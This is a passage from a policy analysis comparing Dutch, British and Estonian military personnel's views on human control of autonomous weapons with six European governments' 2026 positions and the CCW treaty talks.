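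Question wording can affect survey results considerably. Masuhr and Schaal (2026), in *Die Einschläge kommen näher*, report a 2025 survey of about 2,500 members of the German public, of whom 41 per cent opposed AI in autonomous weapons and 27 per cent supported it. When the question explicitly mentioned autonomous decisions to kill, opposition rose by about ten percentage points and support fell by about ten. The respondents were civilians, but there is no obvious reason why soldiers would respond differently to such a change, so a ten-point gap between surveys of two armies could come entirely from how the questions were worded.

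### The soldiers' associations

For *The Future of European Defence II* (2025), EUROMIL, a European federation of military associations and trade unions, collected 13 responses from associations in ten countries, including Germany, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands. Associations answered the survey, not their individual members, so 92.3 per cent means 12 of the 13 responses. The three Portuguese associations together counted three times as much as the German one.

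The published results cover European defence policy, recruitment, pay and working conditions. The closest topic to autonomous weapons is "emerging and disruptive technologies", which ten of the 13 responses listed as an area for closer cooperation between the EU and NATO. That phrase usually includes AI, along with many other technologies. An association that wants such cooperation might want joint weapons programmes or joint limits on them.

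The associations state no position on human control of weapons in their published responses. In the Europe Day statement it issued at its general assembly, EUROMIL (2025) called for better equipment, legal protections and decent working conditions, but it took no position on human control either. EUROMIL's *Position papers* from 2015 to 2019 cover subjects such as pensions, working time and depleted uranium, and none is about AI or autonomous weapons. EUROMIL may have published a later paper on the subject, or a national association may have published its own position.

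The paper on depleted uranium suggests that the federation is willing to comment on weapons that affect its members. Autonomous weapons would affect them too, since soldiers might have to answer in court for a machine's mistake or work beside an armed robot. An association could ask its members about legal protection and safety without taking a side on a ban.

### Forces missing from these studies

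None of these studies questioned French, Polish, Italian or Spanish service personnel about autonomous weapons. Associations from Italy and Spain answered EUROMIL's survey, but none from France or Poland did. Germany is effectively missing too, because 24 psychology students cannot represent the Bundeswehr and nobody asked them about weapons. Masuhr and Schaal point out that surveys of the public can show little about the armed forces' own limits.

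The most important omission from the European studies is the Ukrainian armed forces, because they have used drones on a large scale under constant jamming. The only Ukrainian in these studies is the drone commander in Schipper's thesis, who discussed access to target data but not how much control a human should have.

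## How personnel views compare with government positions in 2026

The Netherlands, Britain, Estonia, Germany, France and Norway all accept that people must keep control over autonomous weapons, and most of the personnel questioned by researchers want that too. Governments and personnel may disagree about when a person has to exercise this control. Government policies often allow a commander to do it before launch, by limiting where, when and against what a weapon may act. Many interviewees wanted a human to make the final decision, which seems to happen later.

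This comparison is limited to Dutch, British and Estonian personnel, because the German and Norwegian surveys had no questions about autonomous weapons and there is no comparable French study. The government policies are current, but the Dutch experiment took place in 2017 and the Estonian interviews in 2021.

### What the six governments want

Since 2021 Germany and France have promoted a "two-tier approach" to autonomous weapons, which the European Union also supports. States would ban those that nobody can use in line with international humanitarian law and regulate the rest so that people keep control of them. The Lieber Institute finds that Germany and France apply this approach differently. Germany holds that humans must make life-and-death decisions and keep control at all times. France would ban weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command.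 It accepts "partially autonomous" weapons if people have sufficient control throughout the weapon's life, including when they program it and set its operating limits.

Britain told the United Nations in 2024 that no state should develop or deploy weapons that lack context-appropriate human involvement. But it considers existing law adequate and has declined to support negotiations on a binding treaty. The Lieber Institute places the Netherlands nearer to Britain than to Germany because the Dutch also stress the circumstances of each attack over a rigid definition of control. That emphasis is compatible with the ban that Dutch ministers promised to support in a 2022 letter, because they declined in that letter to define meaningful human control.

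Norway's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General pursuant to UNGA resolution 79/239* (2025) sets out principles for military AI other than autonomous weapons, so it does not name any weapon that Norway would ban. It calls for meaningful human control and for an interface that lets people notice and correct unintended behaviour. Norway wants these safeguards most where AI is closest to the use of force, including in programs that only advise commanders.

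Estonia's position is the hardest to establish. It co-sponsored draft articles with Britain and the United States, according to *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, an archive of the Geneva talks kept by the campaign group Reaching Critical Will. A paper by Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) lists 44 states that declared themselves ready to negotiate that November. France and Germany are on the list, but Estonia and Britain are not, nor is the Netherlands, which chaired the talks.

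| Country | What it would prohibit | Human role it requires | Does it want a treaty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Fully autonomous weapons | Meaningful human control, to a degree that depends on the situation | Yes, a ban on fully autonomous weapons |
| Britain | Weapons without context-appropriate human involvement, as a matter of policy | Context-appropriate human involvement throughout the weapon's life | No |
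| Estonia | Unclear | Human decisions on lethal force, under the EU's common position | Not among the states ready to negotiate in November 2025 |
| Germany | Weapons that cannot comply with the law | Human control at all times, through both design and use | Yes |
| France | Weapons completely outside human control and the chain of command | Sufficient control over the weapon's whole life | Yes, within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons |
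| Norway | Not specified in its 2025 submission | Meaningful human control and the means to correct the system | Ready to negotiate an instrument |

All four governments could condemn fully autonomous weapons in similar words and still disagree considerably about existing weapons. One example is the Harpy, a munition dating from the 1980s that searches for radars without human supervision in flight. The French ban would probably not prevent an officer from launching one, because a commander within the chain of command would have chosen the area and ordered the launch. Under British policy, whether the launch was allowed would depend on how tightly the commander had limited the mission. The German requirement of control "at all times" suggests that somebody should be able to intervene, but Germany also counts control that engineers build into the design. The advice that the Dutch government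 accepted describes fully autonomous weapons in two ways, one of which covers the Harpy.

The European Defence Fund, which pays for joint military research and development, makes meaningful human control over lethal decisions a condition of its grants. The fund supports a new ground robot project led by Estonia's Milrem, so the condition should apply to that project. The condition does not apply to weapons that governments fund on their own.

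### The Geneva talks and the review conference

Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired the expert group in Geneva from 2024 to 2026. The group's task was to agree on "elements of an instrument", meaning possible rules that states could later turn into a treaty or a voluntary code. He told Reuters in March 2026 that progress was urgently needed (Le Poidevin, 2026).

Support for negotiations was growing. In September 2025, 42 states said the draft was good enough to start negotiations from. Britain did not join them. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* criticized this because Britain had repeatedly called these talks its preferred forum. A year later the number had reached 76, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, which tracks state positions for the campaign Stop Killer Robots.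 Seventy of them were parties to the convention, a majority of its 128 members. Some of the 76 had not said whether they wanted a legally binding result.

The convention works by consensus, so any party can block a decision even if a majority supports it. The expert group adopted its report on 4 September 2026, but Magnus Løvold, who writes a newsletter on the talks and favours a treaty, called it heavily watered down and blamed the United States and Russia.

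The convention's review conference, which opened on 16 November, had to decide on the next steps. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reports that seven states, none of them among the six compared here, had asked for 25 days of negotiations in 2027 on a binding protocol. A later proposal allowed negotiations until 2028. It had majority support at the start of the week, but *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that delegates then weakened it repeatedly to win over Russia and the United States. At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the text still included an instruction to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases, and both had been removed by half past three.

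The parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument during 2027 and 2028 and to decide afterwards whether it will be binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The talks will continue with a deadline and a draft, but Russia or the United States can still veto any binding rule at the end. For at least the next two years, European commanders will have to rely on existing law and their own governments' policies to know how much control they must keep.

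### Al Carns and the human in the loop

In late May 2026 Al Carns, then Britain's armed forces minister and a former Royal Marine, gave an interview after a drone industry summit in Riga. He said that he always called for a human in the loop, but that Britain needed to be able to "take the human out of the loop when required", since its adversaries would not worry about keeping one there. *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*, the Financial Times article in which the interview appeared, also reported that some officials wanted human involvement to be optional.

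Carns insisted that this was consistent with government policy and said Britain would stick to its strict rules. He added that some British missiles could already fly forward, identify targets and strike them.

Whether he was right depends on what he meant by the loop. If he meant that a weapon may sometimes strike without a person approving that strike, the 2022 policy already allows it, because people can control a weapon through limits they set beforehand. His usual rule of a human in the loop is then stricter than the policy, and his exception matches it. But if he meant that a weapon could operate with no appropriate human involvement at any stage, he contradicted the policy. The first reading fits his other remarks better.

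Press reports made the change sound larger than this. The 2022 policy contains no rule that humans must always choose the targets, but the Financial Times described the existing constraint as such a rule, and Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) wrote that officials were considering lifting it. Jessica Dorsey, an international law specialist at Utrecht University, told the Financial Times that no specific British commitment explicitly bans removing humans from targeting decisions, but warned that removing them could put pressure on the law about responsibility and the protection of civilians.

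The Ministry of Defence does not appear to have published a separate clarification of the interview or changed the policy since. In February, the government had already begun reviewing how it regulates uncrewed and autonomous systems in defence, and that review could still lead to a policy change.

Carns has a military background, but he was speaking as a minister. The Financial Times also cited a senior British military official who had said in a lecture the previous December that machines were "already hunting humans on the battlefield in Ukraine". This suggests that politicians aren't the only ones worried about unrestrained opponents, but it doesn't show how many British officers share that worry or what rule they would prefer.

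### Speed, jamming and unrestrained opponents

Carns gave only a one-sentence argument for autonomy. The fuller case rests partly on speed. A missile flying at five times the speed of sound covers about 1.7 kilometres a second. If a ship's radar first detects it 25 kilometres away, the crew has about 15 seconds to recognise it, decide whether to fire and shoot it down, and less if several missiles arrive together. Nobody can exercise much judgement in that time, so requiring a person to approve each shot would add little control, and the delay could kill the crew.

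Speed also matters in attack. In a London Tech Week speech published by the UK government, Britain's chief of the defence staff discussed "decision making advantage" and the OODA loop, a model of fighting as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The side that completes the cycle faster can act before its opponent has understood the situation. An army that waits for human approval at every step could make better individual decisions and still lose to one that does not wait.

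Jamming is probably the more important problem for a land war in Europe. Strike approval requires a working radio link, so an enemy who can jam the link can stop the weapon from attacking. Suppose a defending army sends 100 drones against a column of tanks, and jamming cuts contact with 80 of them. If an operator must approve every strike, at most 20 drones can attack, so soldiers will have to stop the tanks at close range and more soldiers will die. If the drones may finish the attack by themselves, most of the 80 might still be useful.

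According to the Financial Times, Ukraine already uses a drone called Saker Scout that can locate and strike infantry and 47 preset categories of military equipment. Russia is thought to use Lancet drones in a similar way, although it is unclear how much people are involved.

The moral argument is that limiting weapons more than the law requires protects no one if it causes a country to lose a defensive war. More of its soldiers die, and its civilians may end up under the rule of an army that commits war crimes. On this view, a government that refuses autonomy has to justify that choice to the people who suffer for it. One of Schipper's Dutch interviewees similarly called refusal potentially unethical.

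The reply is that an army that copies its opponent's methods gives up what it is defending. Camosy (2026) argues in *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?*, an American opinion piece, that leaving human lives to robots without human input goes against the principles of "our civilization". Another of Schipper's interviewees made a similar argument about the law of war. European governments ask their soldiers to fight for a society in which somebody must be able to justify taking a life. If these governments let machines kill people because the enemy does, they let the enemy decide which of their principles they keep.

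The reply also exposes a weakness in Carns's argument. An opponent's disregard for a rule is not a sufficient reason to drop it, because the same reasoning would permit shooting prisoners. An army has a duty to spare civilians and wounded soldiers whatever its enemy does. The armed forces may suffer too, and The Conversation's *Britain's plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity* warns that a more lethal British military could lose some of its integrity.

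But shooting prisoners is always wrong, while sending an autonomous weapon against tanks in an empty area may be lawful. An army that adopts a lawful method from its opponent gives up a principle only if it believed that a human must approve every strike. The reply is convincing for the people who do believe this. For those who object to autonomous weapons only because the weapons make mistakes, it matters much more whether a commander can keep the mistakes rare.

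Speed and jamming are reasons to do without last-moment approval, but not without limits on the area, time and type of target, because a commander can set those limits before the missile arrives or the link fails. The army with 100 drones could restrict them to a road that civilians have left and program them to end their mission after twenty minutes.

Jamming can still make an autonomous weapon less reliable. On 7 May 2026, two Ukrainian drones aimed at a Russian oil facility hit one in Latvia by mistake. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. Western officials told the Financial Times that the Latvian military was discussing a more specific theory, that jamming had disrupted the drones and they had locked on to the wrong facility by themselves. If that is correct, autonomous targeting failed because of jamming, which is one of the reasons to want it. A human operator might not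 have prevented the strike, because jamming could also have cut the operator's link to the drones, but a rule that drones must abort an attack when they lose track of their position might have.

The case for autonomy is therefore strongest for a ship under missile attack and weakest for a weapon that seeks out people to attack. Many attacks on vehicles fall between these cases, and the limits a commander sets matter most there.

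### Personnel and policy, issue by issue

The table compares what Dutch, British and Estonian personnel have said with government policies in 2026. "Agreement" means that their views are broadly in line with the policy, not that a representative sample of soldiers supports it.

| Issue | Result | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves an attack | Disagreement | Many interviewees wanted a human to make the final decision, while Dutch, British and French policy can accept limits that people set before launch. |
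| Defensive systems and attacks on people | Agreement | Dutch and British policy allows more autonomy in ship defence than near civilians, and the few people with military roles or experience who discussed ship defence mostly did too. |
| Responsibility for errors | Agreement | Personnel and governments both want people to answer for errors, although some Dutch interviewees doubted that the law could achieve this. |
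| Legal review | Agreement | Dutch interviewees supported the reviews that all six governments must carry out, but researchers have not put the question to British or Estonian personnel. |
| Ban or regulation | No evidence | Estonian interviewees generally preferred rules to a ban, but there is no count of their answers and no comparable study of Dutch or British personnel. |

The agreement on attacks against people could disappear if the question were more precise. Before the last expert session, the ICRC (2026) proposed adding a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. It also wanted to restrict the remaining weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and warships, which would exclude a house that soldiers are using. In 2021, the Dutch advisers rejected a complete ban on targeting people.

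Nobody has asked military personnel about the ICRC's proposal, but they might be more sympathetic to it than their governments are. Almost all the Estonian interviewees doubted that a machine could tell fighters from civilians, and an officer with that doubt has good reason to support the proposal. The same officer might oppose it after watching drones stop an infantry assault in Ukraine.

The Estonian interviewees wanted the law to settle in advance who is responsible for a machine's errors. Norway's submission comes close to this by requiring an unambiguous decision about who has authority over an AI system and who is responsible for using it.

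Governments that carry out legal reviews may apply different standards. Norway asks only that AI be "sufficiently" explainable, while the Netherlands promises models and data that are explainable at all times. Norway's standard is easier to meet, but it leaves reviewers to decide what is sufficient.

The Geneva talks have so far not produced a ban, as some Estonian interviewees expected. Dutch officers might support the ban their government has proposed because it would still allow the Goalkeeper gun. Personnel who think a human should approve every strike would want a much wider ban, while others might fear that any treaty would restrict only the countries that obey it.

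### The final decision and the decision to deploy

The disagreement in the first row of the table may only be about wording. "A human makes the final decision" can mean that a person approves the strike just before it happens, or that a person makes the last human decision, which for a weapon without a radio link is the decision to launch it. Governments use equally ambiguous language. Germany's statement that humans must make the decision over life and death could mean either.

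The existing studies differ on whether a human should approve an attack before it happens or can exercise control through the decision to deploy the weapon. The Dutch experts of 2022, most of them civilians, preferred a system that asks permission before attacking, while the legal policymaker in Schipper's study accepted control through deployment in some places. The Estonian interviewees wanted a human to make the final decision, which could mean either. But they also held the commander who orders the weapon's use responsible for any crimes, which makes most sense if that order is the final decision.

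A researcher could test this by describing a loitering munition that recognises armoured vehicles to several groups of officers and changing only the human role. In one version, the commander has checked that a road is free of civilians and sends the munition there for half an hour, during which it may strike without further approval. In another, the commander sets the same limits, but an operator must also approve each strike. In a third, the munition circles over a town for six hours with no such checks, and an operator has a few seconds to approve each strike. The officers would say whether they would be willing to order the attack, and then who they think made the final decision.

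If most officers accepted the first version and said that the commander had made the final decision, their views would not really conflict with Dutch, British or French policy. If they rejected it but accepted the second, there would be a real conflict. Officers who accepted the third version would be requiring only approval, which is a lower standard than their governments set.

The survey should also ask what the munition ought to do if jamming cuts the link before the operator has answered. Respondents who want an operator to approve the strike should say that it must not attack, while those satisfied with the commander's limits could let it continue. Saying only that they want a human in the loop would not settle the question, and Carns's remarks suggest that ministers may soon have to decide it for them.

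If personnel views really do conflict with government policy, the conflict would cause trouble in the field. Suppose a captain believes that a person should approve every strike, and a superior orders the captain to launch a munition that strikes without that approval. The order may be lawful and follow national policy. If the munition then destroys an ambulance, the captain may have to answer for a strike that the captain never regarded as a human decision. Some officers would refuse to use such a weapon or would restrict it so much that it became useless. Training could explain the policy but might not change their minds. A government would do better to learn of the objection before it buys the weapon.

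Even if personnel views and government positions do not conflict, governments still have a likely public misunderstanding to correct. When a minister promises a human in the loop, people will probably imagine an operator watching the target and deciding whether to fire. They may be surprised to learn that a commander looking at a map made the decision half an hour earlier.
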